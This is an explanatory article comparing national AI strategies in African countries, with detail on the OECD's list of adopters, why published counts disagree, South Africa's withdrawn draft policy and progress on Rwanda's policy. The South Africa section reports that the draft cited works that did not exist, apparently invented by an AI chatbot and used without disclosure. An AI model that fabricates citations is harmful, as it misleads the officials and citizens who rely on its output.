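# National AI strategies in African countries, compared with those of the EU, Japan and other early movers

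## What is a national AI strategy?

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). It sets out the government's goals, the sectors where the government wants AI in use first, and the actions it intends to take. Canada published the first in 2017, by most accounts, and Mauritius published Africa's first a year later. Most other African plans date from 2023 or after.

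Governments publish national AI strategies under various titles, including "action plan" and "strategic program". In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states and territories for documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered a whole country. This excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI, as well as Canada's AI plan for its own civil service. They found 95 countries with a strategy by the end of 2025, up from 68 three years earlier, and another 30 with one in progress.

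Some countries call their national AI strategy a policy. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), a World Bank handbook for officials, uses "strategy" for the vision and priorities and "policy" for the specific rules and initiatives that follow. Governments rarely observe this distinction. Rwanda's National AI Policy, for example, has a vision, a mission, objectives and an implementation plan, so it is effectively a strategy.

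A strategy is a draft until it is approved. A government launches a strategy by announcing it publicly, and adopts it when the cabinet or an equivalent body approves it. These steps can be months or years apart, which is one reason lists of strategies disagree. Nigeria's government published a draft in August 2024, but the OECD's 2026 case study *AI governance in Africa* lists 2025 as the year of adoption.

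### Strategies, frameworks, ethics guidelines and laws

*Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes national AI strategies as aspirational documents. A government uses a strategy to name the areas it plans to regulate or develop and to outline how it will do so. A strategy is not legally binding, and publishing one does not ordinarily create an institution. Later legislation may add binding duties, penalties and a regulator with legal powers.

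The EU went through this sequence. The European Commission published a first statement of its AI strategy in April 2018 and a coordinated plan that December, in which it raised the need for new legislation to fill gaps in the EU's safety and liability rules. Yilma and Wodajo trace the EU's AI Act of 2024 to that passage. Ethiopia is partway through the same sequence. Its Council of Ministers endorsed an AI policy in 2024, and staff at the Ethiopian AI Institute, a state body, then drafted a bill that would ban certain AI systems, define the Institute's regulatory powers and introduce criminal sanctions. The drafters largely copied the EU's risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, so that a hospital's diagnostic system faces closer oversight than a low-risk tool.

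Governments do not always keep to this order. Morocco's government proposed an AI bill without having published a strategy. Kenya had a strategy by 2025, and its senators considered an Artificial Intelligence Bill in 2026. Whitehead (2026) reported on the news site iAfrica in early December that a Senate committee wanted the bill to wait for a national policy, which would be separate from the strategy. Other laws can still cover AI in countries without an AI law. Most African countries already have relevant rules on data protection, consumer protection or cybersecurity, and according to the OECD case study, strengthening these is often more feasible than writing new legislation.

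A policy framework is a preliminary document in which a government sets out principles and themes before committing to a full strategy or policy. South Africa published one in 2024. The draft policy that grew out of it had appeared by April 2026, and *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (Whitehead, 2026) explains what it meant for companies. By November officials were already rewriting the draft. They told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on the new text, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026), while the members were considering a separate AI act. The framework, policy and law were thus three different pieces of work. Counts of national strategies depend on how such cases are treated. The OECD lists South Africa, Togo and Uganda separately as countries whose strategies are still under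 development, whereas Faveri and Bhasin count a policy framework as a strategy if it meets their two conditions.

Ethics guidelines set out principles for designing and using AI, such as fairness, transparency and respect for privacy. Unlike a strategy, they don't specify what the government will build or pay for. Some governments issue both. In June 2026, Libya's prime minister, Abdulhamid Dbaiba, announced an ethics charter alongside a strategy of 35 initiatives (Whitehead, 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*). Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November to accompany its strategy for 2026–2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*).

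### The usual parts

Most national AI strategies have a similar structure. Nigeria's draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) has a typical layout, with a vision and guiding principles, strategic objectives, "pillars", an implementation plan, and risks with ways to reduce them. Pillars are the headings under which a government groups its actions. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, who drew on more than 30 strategies for their handbook, advise having five to eight pillars.

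The vision is a statement of what the government wants from AI, and the objectives break it into goals. Rwanda's vision is to become a global centre for AI research and innovation. Ireland's is to lead internationally in using AI to benefit its population. Officials working from these two visions could reasonably fund different things. A vision helps officials choose what to fund, and without one a ministry has no agreed basis for rejecting a project.

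Priority sectors are the few parts of the economy or public services on which a strategy concentrates. According to *Strategising AI at the National Level*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, governments commonly use their strategies to explain how they will invest in AI to build on their comparative advantages. Some pick particular industries for this. In a World Bank sample of 30 strategies, 25 gave priority to healthcare, and 13 each to agriculture, education and manufacturing. A government that names no sectors, or nearly all of them, spreads scarce money and even scarcer specialists thinly.

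Most plans then turn to what a country needs before it can use AI at scale. Skills are the broadest item, covering basic AI literacy in schools, training for civil servants and the training of engineers. Officials from 12 African countries, who met in Nairobi in March 2026 at the workshop behind the OECD case study, described skills shortages that weaken both regulators and companies and that emigration makes worse. A country that lacks these skills can still buy AI systems, but its people will struggle to adapt them or tell whether they work.

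Compute is the computing hardware and capacity needed to train and run AI systems. A country can get it by building data centres, by renting it over the internet from cloud companies, or, for small models, by using phones and other devices. The Nairobi participants named compute and connectivity among their most persistent constraints. Cost is one obstacle, but access to specialised chips also depends on geopolitics and a concentrated world market, and data centres need reliable electricity and water. If a strategy does not address compute, local researchers and start-ups have to rely on what foreign providers offer, at the prices those providers set.

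Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share and use data, and that keep the data accurate and usable. It belongs in an AI strategy because a government that plans only for compute may end up with computers but no local data to use on them. For example, an advisory service for farmers needs soil maps, weather records and market prices, and even the most advanced model cannot give reliable local advice without them. Language is a similar problem, because developers train most commercial models on little text in African languages.

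The ethics part names the harms the government will guard against, such as biased decisions or leaks of personal information, and often the rules it expects to write. Of the 74 English-language strategies that Faveri and Bhasin analysed, 68 had ethical AI use as a principle. But only 23 had human rights among their goals, and fewer than 35 included respect for human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language but do little to act on it. If a strategy leaves ethics out, citizens have nothing to cite when a public system treats them unfairly, and a list of virtues alone gives them only slightly more.

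The remaining parts concern execution. A lead institution is responsible for the whole strategy. It is often the ministry for digital affairs, as it was in Rwanda while the policy was being written, and sometimes a specialised body, such as the National AI Agency that Rwanda's government approved in 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). A dedicated body can coordinate across sectors, but it takes time to set up and costs money to run. Without a lead institution, ministries start overlapping projects and nobody has the authority to follow up on those that stall.

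An implementation plan assigns each action to an institution. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya recommend stating who is responsible for each action, what they will produce, how it will be measured, and by when. Without such a plan, a reader can't tell whether an action is late or was never started. For its skills priority, Rwanda listed six activities over five fiscal years, each with a lead body, and chose one main indicator, the number of professionals trained in data and AI-related skills.

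Indicators measure a strategy's progress. Some track outputs, which a programme delivers itself, such as the number of people trained. Others track outcomes, the economic changes the programme was meant to help bring about, such as the share of firms that offer AI-based services. A government that tracks only outputs can meet all its targets without changing the economy much. According to *Indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), most strategies contain aspirational plans with no roadmap or means of tracking it, and governments that do set up monitoring tend to disclose it later, as Germany and France did in updates to their plans and Canada did in separate reports.

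A strategy may also include a budget, which shows whether the finance ministry has agreed to any of it. The OECD's Policy Navigator, an online catalogue of national AI policies, has fields for whether budget information is available, who developed a strategy and who carries it out. An unfunded plan depends on whatever each ministry can spare, or on foreign money. Both are uncertain in much of Africa, where governments face tight budgets and falling development aid, and where the benefits of AI will come long after governments have to pay for it.

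### Why governments write them

Responsibility for AI is spread across many government bodies. A health ministry buys diagnostic software, an education ministry decides what schools teach about AI, and a data protection authority handles complaints. Drafting a strategy gives these bodies a reason to meet and a text to agree on. Drafting usually takes eight to ten months, and Bjurman Bergman and Appaya recommend assigning it to a task force drawn from across government. Egypt formed a National Council for Artificial Intelligence, with ministry representatives and independent experts, to oversee its strategy's drafting and execution.

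A government can also use a published strategy to show investors, technology companies and donors (the foreign governments, agencies and foundations that give money or expert help for development) where it wants their involvement. In 2024 Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, closed the workshop on the country's strategy by announcing partnerships with the American company Cisco and others. The wish to attract attention may explain some of the grander language in these documents. Of the 74 strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied, 59 included the goal of becoming an AI leader, though not every country can achieve this.

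Some governments measure themselves against readiness indexes, which rank countries by how well prepared their governments are to use AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights, for instance, ranked 193 countries on 39 indicators in 2023. Scores for poorer countries deserve more caution, because the compilers often lack public data there and use indirect measures instead.

Strategies are also used in diplomacy. In 2024 Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the African Union's executive commission, told ministers that the Union's AI strategy would serve as an advocacy instrument in talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted that September. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the AU strategy's main purpose was to win a voice in those talks, ahead of governing AI within Africa. They are less sure about national strategies. Policymakers have seldom said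 why they chose a strategy over other instruments, and a strategy may begin a long process of lawmaking or may not lead to any laws.

Not every government needs a national AI strategy, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya say at the start of their handbook on writing one. A government can instead include AI in a broader digital strategy, issue rules sector by sector, or sign up to international principles and rely on its existing regulators. A country missing from lists of national strategies may therefore still have an AI policy. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya think national strategies work best where there is already some central leadership and some agreement between national and local authorities.

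## Which African governments have published one?

The OECD's case study has the fullest recent list of African national AI strategies, based on information available in April 2026. It names 17 of Africa's 54 countries as adopters. The table starts from that list, takes titles and periods from the OECD's references, and adds what governments have done since, mainly in Libya, Zimbabwe and South Africa. Where a row reads only "adopted", the OECD gives the year of adoption and no further detail. A dash marks a title or period that the OECD does not list.

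| Country | Year | Title | Status in December 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Adopted; update planned for 2026 | — |
| Egypt | 2020; second edition 2025 | National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Adopted | 2025–2030 (second edition) |
| Rwanda | 2022 | The National AI Policy | Adopted | Five fiscal years |
| Tunisia | 2022 | National AI Strategy: Unlocking Tunisia's capabilities potential | Adopted | — |
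| Benin | 2023 | National Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy | Adopted | 2023–2027 |
| Ghana | 2023 | National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Adopted | 2023–2033 |
| Senegal | 2023 | National strategy and roadmap on AI (in French) | Adopted | — |
| Algeria | 2024 | — | Adopted | — |
| Ethiopia | 2024 | National AI policy | Adopted by the Council of Ministers | — |
| Mauritania | 2024 | The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Mauritania | On the OECD's list of adopters, but the file is a draft | — |
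| Zambia | 2024 | National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Adopted | 2024–2026 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2024 or 2025 | National AI strategy (in French) | Adopted | — |
| Kenya | 2025 | Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Adopted | 2025–2030 |
| Lesotho | 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Policy and Implementation Plan | Unclear: on the OECD's lists of adopters and of strategies under development | — |
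| Nigeria | 2025; draft 2024 | National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Adopted | — |
| Libya | 2025; launched again 2026 | National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Launched 1 June 2026 | 2025–2030, later 2026–2030 |
| Zimbabwe | 2025 or 2026 | Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy | Adopted by cabinet, October 2025 | 2026–2030 |
| South Africa | 2026 | Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy | Draft, withdrawn 26 April 2026 | 2025/26–2027/28 |
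| Togo, Uganda | — | — | Under development | — |

The OECD links to a copy on a government website for nine of the 17 adopters (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritania, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda and Zambia). The evidence for the others is weaker. Ghana's link goes to a file on Google Drive, Zimbabwe's to Veritas (a group that publishes Zimbabwean legal texts), and Tunisia's to a copy on a Japanese university's site. The OECD credits the Tunisian document to an agency that promotes scientific research, so it is hard to tell whether Tunisia's cabinet approved it.

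The OECD's references include no document for Algeria, Ethiopia or Libya. This matters little for Ethiopia, because its Council of Ministers endorsed the policy in 2024. The only evidence for Algeria's entry is the OECD's own statement.

Some of the plans are also old. Mauritius wrote its strategy in 2018, before the current generation of AI systems existed, and its government planned an update for 2026. Zambia's strategy expires at the end of 2026.

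### Dates that do not match

The OECD lists Zimbabwe as an adopter under both 2023 and 2026, but its references contain a document only for 2026. According to the Zimbabwean news site Bulawayo24, the cabinet approved the strategy in October 2025 and planned to launch it in March 2026. If adoption means cabinet approval, the correct year is 2025. The 2023 entry may refer to an earlier draft or be a mistake.

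The OECD also lists Lesotho twice under 2025, once among the recent adopters and once among countries that have a policy framework and are still developing a strategy. The two entries can't both be right. The title of Lesotho's document describes a policy with an implementation plan, which fits the first entry better.

Libya's dates are the most confusing, because its government seems to have launched one plan twice. On 14 October 2025 the General Information Authority, a state body, held a workshop in Tripoli with a UN regional commission on how to prepare a strategy, according to the Libya Herald's *General Information Authority organizes workshop to prepare a national strategy* (2025). About two weeks later, according to a Libya Herald headline, the Authority published a strategy for 2025–2030. An official added that version to the OECD's online catalogue in April 2026 as the *National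 Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Libya 2025–2030* (2026). The Libyan Information Technology Foundation's site, technology.ly, still dated the strategy 2025–2030 in its description of a 26 April meeting about moving from development to implementation.

The strategy that Prime Minister Dbaiba launched on 1 June covers 2026–2030. iAfrica lists six pillars, including governance, legislation and ethics, and infrastructure and data, which are also pillars of the 2025–2030 version. The two are probably the same plan with a new start date. An undated third document, Digital Watch's *Libya's National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, describes a policy under which the government would draft a national charter on AI ethics. Dbaiba announced such a charter at the June launch, so the policy presumably came earlier.

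Other conflicts are smaller. The OECD dates Côte d'Ivoire's strategy to 2025 in its list of adopters but to 2024 in its references. It dates the first edition of Egypt's strategy to 2020, while other lists commonly give 2021. The 2023 date for Ghana is the first year of the ten-year period in the strategy's title and doesn't show when, or whether, the cabinet approved it. The file name of Nigeria's final version contains the date 19 September 2025, more than a year after the draft, so a list compiled between the two could reasonably have counted Nigeria as having a strategy or as still drafting one.

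A one-year difference in a plan's date matters little for understanding what the plan contains, but more for working out which country moved first or how long a government took to approve a draft.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of African countries with a national AI strategy include 12, 15 and 16. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure of 12, taken from an earlier source. Its 12 countries are Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tunisia and Zambia.

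The OECD counts 17 countries to their 12. It leaves out South Africa, whose 2024 document it treats as a framework, and includes six countries that they do not: Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania and Zimbabwe. Some of these adopted their plans too recently for an older list to include them. Azime and colleagues, for instance, describe Kenya as still working on a draft, although the OECD links to a Kenyan government file from March 2025.

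An outdated count can affect later work. Azime and colleagues assessed which African languages are ready for use in AI safety tests, and treated a national AI policy as one sign of readiness. They found that 41 of the 57 African languages in a standard translation test are spoken in at least one country with a policy, but they might have got a different number using the OECD's list.

Definitions would produce disagreement even if every list were up to date. Consider three ways of counting from the same OECD entries.

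Probably fewer than 15 African countries have a cabinet-approved AI strategy. The closest thing to a record of approvals is the OECD's list of adoption years, which covers 17 countries when Zimbabwe is counted once. Two of these are doubtful, because the OECD also lists Lesotho's strategy as in development, and Mauritania's ministry labelled its file "Draft" and dated it April 2024. Leaving them out gives 15, but that total assumes every adoption year marks a cabinet decision, which the OECD's list does not show for countries such as Tunisia.

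**Any finished document that a government has published.** Cabinet approval no longer matters here. Lesotho comes back in, and the total is 16.

If drafts count, Mauritania is included again too, bringing the total to 17. South Africa's draft policy would have raised it to 18 for 16 days in April 2026, before the minister withdrew it. The total now depends on whether South Africa's 2024 framework counts, as it could under Faveri and Bhasin's rule. Togo and Uganda are excluded under all of these definitions because the OECD has no document from either and knows of their plans only from the Nairobi workshop.

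Small choices like these are enough to produce the totals of 15 and 16. People who quote a total seldom give the definition behind it, so readers usually can't tell whether two sources disagree about the facts or only about the definition.

Worldwide counts differ in the same way. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 countries with a strategy at the end of 2025. Six months later, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) counted "more than 80". Its number is lower because the World Bank's team included only stand-alone frameworks that set out both a vision and an action plan, and only if they could find the full text online. They made exceptions for sector-based strategies from Lebanon and Switzerland.

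### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa, which has one of the continent's largest economies and several of its leading universities, has no national AI strategy as of December 2026, but its government has published a draft. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies received 32 submissions on its August 2024 policy framework. Officials used these, along with consultations inside government, to write the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The cabinet approved the draft for public comment in a decision dated 25 March 2026. The department published the 86-page draft in the Government Gazette on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June.

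Officials called their text a work in progress. They had deliberately left some of the wording open, such as a proposal to "establish guidelines", so that companies and specialists could help define the terms. The ambitious proposals included an AI ethics board, ombudsperson structures, supercomputing facilities to help start-ups and small firms, and AI teaching from primary school to university.

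The draft also set out a three-year schedule. The government would finalise the policy in 2025/26, bring in rules for high-risk uses of AI and adopt sector strategies in 2026/27, and carry out the rest in 2027/28. South Africa's financial year ends on 31 March, so the period for finalising the policy had already passed when the draft appeared.

The news site News24 revealed that some of the works in the draft's reference list did not exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi ordered an internal inquiry, which confirmed this, and he withdrew the draft on 26 April. Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

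AI chatbots are known for inventing references that look real. Malatsi later acknowledged a "massive oversight" and a failure to disclose the use of AI in compiling the references, according to a Reuters story carried by The Star, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). The department's internal checks had found no problems. Some of the genuine citations were careless too. A footnote citing a standard deep learning textbook gave the first names of two of its three authors, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, as surnames.

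It is less clear how much the invented references hurt the substance of the policy. Malatsi pointed out that much of the content had faced no significant challenge, and that the draft was meant to invite public input. The government could have replaced the bad citations and continued the consultation, which had 45 days left. But readers cannot check a claim against a source that doesn't exist. The government would also have been asking for comments on proposed standards for everyone else's use of AI in a document that broke the most basic of them. I think most readers would agree that withdrawing it was the right decision, though it has caused a long delay.

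The department told Parliament's communications committee on 26 May that a panel of seven would review the text, recommend changes or cuts, and replace the flawed citations. The new version would go to the cabinet by November 2026 and to the public in January 2027. Mzekandaba (2026) reported on the technology news site ITWeb that the department still hoped to finish within the 2026/27 financial year, to avoid a long policy vacuum. The department had also taken action against two officials, according to Channel Africa.

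On 5 June the cabinet approved the withdrawal, almost six weeks after Malatsi had announced it. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the presidency, said a rework would ensure the policy met its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. Her statement, in SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), gave the draft's publication date as March, but that was when the cabinet approved the draft, which was published in April.

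The timetable then slipped. In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March 2027 (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Daily Maverick). That month he also gave a fuller account of the failure, and his main admission became the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

By late October the drafting team was working to a 30 November deadline, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, but the redraft was due before the cabinet only by March 2027. The public will not see it until the cabinet approves it for comment, Whitehead (2026) reported two days later in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Members of Parliament know little more, since officials declined to brief them in November, as TechCentral also reported in *Officials leave MPs in the dark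 on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

If the cabinet approves the redraft in March and the public again gets 60 days to comment, a final policy cannot arrive before May 2027. That would miss the department's target of the 2026/27 financial year and be more than a year behind the schedule in the withdrawn draft. Whitehead (2026) is more hopeful, describing the delay in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* as an opportunity to write rules into the policy from the start. In the meantime, AI falls under existing laws, among which the draft listed the Protection of Personal Information Act and the Cybercrimes Act.

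South Africa is missing from the map of economies with national AI strategies in the World Bank's 2026 report. A note under the map attributes this to the withdrawal of the draft. In August, McLeod (2026) reported the omission to local readers in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report*.

The World Bank's explanation is a little odd, because its own categories place everything up to "near-final drafts" under strategies in preparation. A draft out for public comment should not have counted as a strategy, so South Africa would probably have been missing from the list in June 2026 even if every reference had been real.

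### Region, language and income

The 17 governments on the OECD's list are a minority, but they include Nigeria, Ethiopia and Egypt, and their countries have roughly half of Africa's population. Six are in West Africa: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritania, Nigeria and Senegal. Four are in North Africa: Algeria, Egypt, Libya and Tunisia. Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius and Rwanda are in the east, and Lesotho, Zambia and Zimbabwe are in the south. The OECD lists no adopter in Central Africa, which stretches from Chad and Cameroon to Angola.

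Publication also varies by language. English is an official or working language in eight of the 17 countries and Arabic in five. Three are French-speaking countries in West Africa, out of roughly 20 African states where French has official status or did until recently. No Portuguese-speaking country is on the list. Part of this gap may arise because researchers who compile such lists work largely in English and can miss a plan that exists only in French or Portuguese.

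The contrast is sharpest between income groups. Of the 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income, 21 of them African, only Rwanda had published a dedicated AI strategy by June 2026, whereas more than half of high-income countries had one. The World Bank remarks that the countries with most to gain from AI may be the least prepared for it. Ethiopia has a strategy and was a low-income country until recently, but it is not among the 25 because the World Bank left it unclassified in 2025.

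The pattern is less regular among middle-income countries. Under the same income classification, the OECD's list includes 12 of Africa's 23 lower-middle-income countries but only three of the eight upper-middle-income ones (Algeria, Libya and Mauritius). South Africa is one of the five missing. A government with very little money and few specialists is therefore unlikely to produce a strategy, but above that level, higher income does not seem to make one more likely. The upper group has only eight countries, so one or two new strategies would change the comparison.

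Several of Africa's most populous countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sudan, are also missing from the OECD's list of adopters. The DRC is the largest of these, with more than 100 million people. In June 2026, World Bank researchers searched online for strategies from low-income countries and found none for the DRC, Sudan or Uganda, though Ugandan officials say they are working on one.

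There is less evidence for the middle-income countries. Azime and colleagues describe Morocco as formulating a policy. Tanzania and Angola appear in neither the OECD's table nor the count by Azime and colleagues, even among the countries still working on a plan. This is weak evidence that neither government has one under way, since such lists contain many errors and the compilers may have missed a draft.

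## What does Rwanda's AI policy promise, and what has come of it?

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, according to *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, a news alert from the consultancy Access Partnership. The OECD dates the policy to 2022, presumably because much of the text existed by then. One online copy, *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022), is dated April 2022. The implementation plan covers the five fiscal years from July 2023 to June 2028, so just over two-thirds of that period had passed by December 2026.

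The government has so far set up an office to run the policy, approved rules for sharing public data and attracted foreign money for AI projects. Skills and compute account for more than half of the planned activities, but there are almost no public figures on progress in either.

Access Partnership also called Rwanda the first African country to design such a policy, and iAfrica made a similar claim in June 2026. Both were wrong, since Mauritius published its strategy in 2018. CIO Africa's *Rwanda launches AI policy to drive economic growth* named Mauritius and Egypt as countries that already had one.

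### Six areas and 14 recommendations

The Ministry of ICT and Innovation led the drafting of Rwanda's AI policy and has published a summary, *The National AI Policy*. The vision is for Rwanda to become a global centre for AI research and innovation, with five national objectives: to make the country Africa's "AI lab" and a champion of responsible AI, to build skills, to open up data, to transform the public sector, and to speed up responsible adoption by companies.

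The actions fall into six priority areas. Three are "enablers", which the country needs before it can use AI widely. Two are "accelerators", meant to spread its use, and one is a "safeguard" against harm.

| Priority area | Role | Recommendations | Activities | One of the indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | 4 | 21 | Professionals trained in data and AI-related skills |
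| Infrastructure and compute | Enabler | 2 | 18 | Change in the cost of cloud services, in Rwandan francs |
| Data | Enabler | 1 | 7 | Amount of open, AI-ready data |
| AI in the public sector | Accelerator | 3 | 10 | AI systems in government use |
| AI in the private sector | Accelerator | 2 | 12 | AI systems on the Rwandan market |
| Ethical guidelines | Safeguard | 2 | 7 | Companies using the guidelines |

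The ministry numbered the activities from 1 to 73 but used 49 and 50 twice, so there are 75.

The skills recommendations cover everyone from primary pupils to working professionals. The government would add AI to school curricula, fund master's and doctoral study together with companies, retrain workers, create apprenticeships, and make it easier for foreign students and researchers to come. On compute, it would help Rwandan companies and researchers get affordable access to international cloud services and try to make Rwanda a host for data centres serving the continent. The only recommendation on data is to make more of it digital and accessible for training AI.

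In the public sector, the government would train regulators, measure the country's AI readiness every year, and use pilots, prizes and a shared risk fund to help ministries start using AI. Companies would get a list of promising projects to invest in and a programme linking start-ups with researchers, and the state would invest in AI companies alongside specialist funds. A Presidential Council on AI, with members from universities and industry, would advise both government and business. The last two recommendations are to put Rwanda's ethical guidelines into practice and to take part in international rule-making.

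The ministry also chose five flagship sectors where it expected AI to bring high rewards: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture. Education is not one of them, although schools and universities have a large part in the skills plans.

Skills take up four of the 14 recommendations in the policy's published summary and 21 of its 75 activities (28%). Counting every workshop and training course in the other areas raises the share of activities to about 40%. Rwandan commentators often say that about 70% of the policy is devoted to skills. Carl Mabuka, who helps run a software company, attributed that figure to the ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, in an opinion piece on the news site allAfrica (2026). Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, also used it in *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to AI Governance* (2026). Ingabire may have meant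 the budget, which the summary does not break down.

### How the ministry wrote it

The fullest account of the drafting is in a playbook for policymakers by GIZ (2025), Germany's development agency. GIZ supported the drafting through its FAIR Forward programme, so it is not a neutral judge of the result.

The ministry formally requested an AI policy in early 2020. It led the work with two other bodies so that the policy would cover regulation as well as strategy. These were the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), which regulates telecoms, and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), a Kigali centre linked to the World Economic Forum.

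The drafters studied Rwanda's AI ecosystem to find strengths to build on and constraints that called for government action. They interviewed more than 35 Rwandan specialists, consulted the OECD and the World Economic Forum, and reviewed other countries' strategies for ideas and blind spots. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops. Two brought together people from six sectors, and in the other six public bodies checked the draft. Participants also answered eight surveys about the ethical guidelines and how to carry out the policy.

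Officials therefore had more chances than companies or academics to change the text after it was drafted. GIZ does not mention any draft published for public comment, such as the one Kenya's government released in January 2025. But the ministries that would have to carry out the policy had already seen it, and GIZ considers this early involvement one of the main strengths of Rwanda's process.

The cabinet approved the policy just over three years after the request. GIZ now advises governments to allow at least 12 months for drafting, nine for validation and six for approval, or 27 months in all.

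### From action to indicator

Three examples show how the implementation plan was meant to work.

**Computing capacity.** In 2023/24, the first fiscal year, the Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), the government's IT agency, was to survey the country's compute and digital infrastructure and choose priorities for improvement. It would then upgrade the infrastructure based on the survey and the ministry's "cloud first" strategy. The indicator is the percentage change in the cost of cloud services in Rwandan francs. This is useful because it measures what start-ups pay, but large cloud companies mostly set their prices in dollars, so a weaker franc could make the figure worse even if RISA did everything right.

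**A continental data centre.** Also in the first year, the Rwanda Development Board, which promotes investment, was to study the economics of very large data centres and then set aside land. RISA would draw up a roadmap for a centre serving the whole continent. The indicator is a blueprint, so the government could meet it without anyone building a centre.

**Data sharing.** The ministry and C4IR were to set up a task force of public and private bodies to write rules for sharing data, and then train the people who would use them. The indicators of progress are the amount of open, AI-ready data available to researchers and the number of times people access or download it.

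The data-sharing work has produced the clearest result of the three. In May 2025, during the plan's second year, the cabinet approved a National Data Sharing Policy, according to the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Under the policy, public institutions sign binding agreements before they exchange data. The policy also separates personal data, which the 2021 data protection law still governs, from the other data that agencies hold. Officials had previously been unsure whether that law allowed them to share data.

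CIPIT does not mention RISA's survey or the data-centre study. The summary gives no targets for its indicators, so readers cannot tell, for example, how many trained professionals would count as success.

### Who was to pay

The full policy has a budget, but the ministry left the amounts out of the summary. Soon after the cabinet approved it, The New Times, a Kigali daily that generally supports the government, reported that the policy would need $76.5 million over five years. At least $1.2 million of this, or about 1.6%, was already funded or budgeted. The newspaper did not say who would pay the rest.

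The recommendations suggest that the government wanted to share the cost with the private sector. It planned a public-private fund for postgraduate study, tax relief for employers who retrain staff, and a fund to invest in start-ups alongside private investors. The tax relief and the investment fund would also cost public money, and the plan called for a study of each before the government committed to it.

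Officials justified the spending by the expected return. A study by the consulting firm McKinsey with the ministry put AI's potential value to Rwanda's economy at $589 million, or 6% of GDP, allAfrica reported. The percentage looks too high. GIZ quotes World Bank figures for 2023 of 14 million people and a GDP of $1,010 per person, which imply an economy of about $14 billion. The $589 million is about 4% of that, so McKinsey probably used an earlier year's GDP. The estimate is also for what AI could add if people used it widely, and it doesn't show that spending $76.5 million would lead to such wide use or the gains from it.

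### What the government has delivered

The ministry planned to open a Responsible AI Office in the policy's first year, and it seems to have done so on time. By June 2024, the last month of that year, Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ministry, had told The New Times that the ministry had set up an AI office. CIPIT found no office quite like it in Kenya, Tanzania or Uganda.

It is hard to tell what the Responsible AI Office achieved. Its job was to coordinate the institutions carrying out the plan, lead some activities itself and monitor the rest. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *The National AI Policy* (2025), updated that December, nobody had yet evaluated the policy, although the government intended to. The office would carry out the evaluation, so it would be judging its own work.

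There is no sign that the Presidential Council exists, and CIPIT does not mention it in its review of Rwanda's institutions. The plan may explain this, because none of its 75 activities is to set up the council and no institution was responsible for doing so.

The ethical guidelines were further along from the start. RURA drafted them alongside the policy, and the ministry's summary describes them as published. According to Mugisha, Rwanda's AI policy has five ethical principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which requires that people can understand how an AI system works. RURA was to hold an annual forum with companies and the public, and to release a new version of the guidelines every three years. The ministry was to add AI ethics to the duties of digital officers across government.

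If the three years began with the cabinet's approval, the first revision was due in 2026. CIPIT's July 2026 review mentions neither a revision nor a forum. There is also no published count of the companies that use the guidelines.

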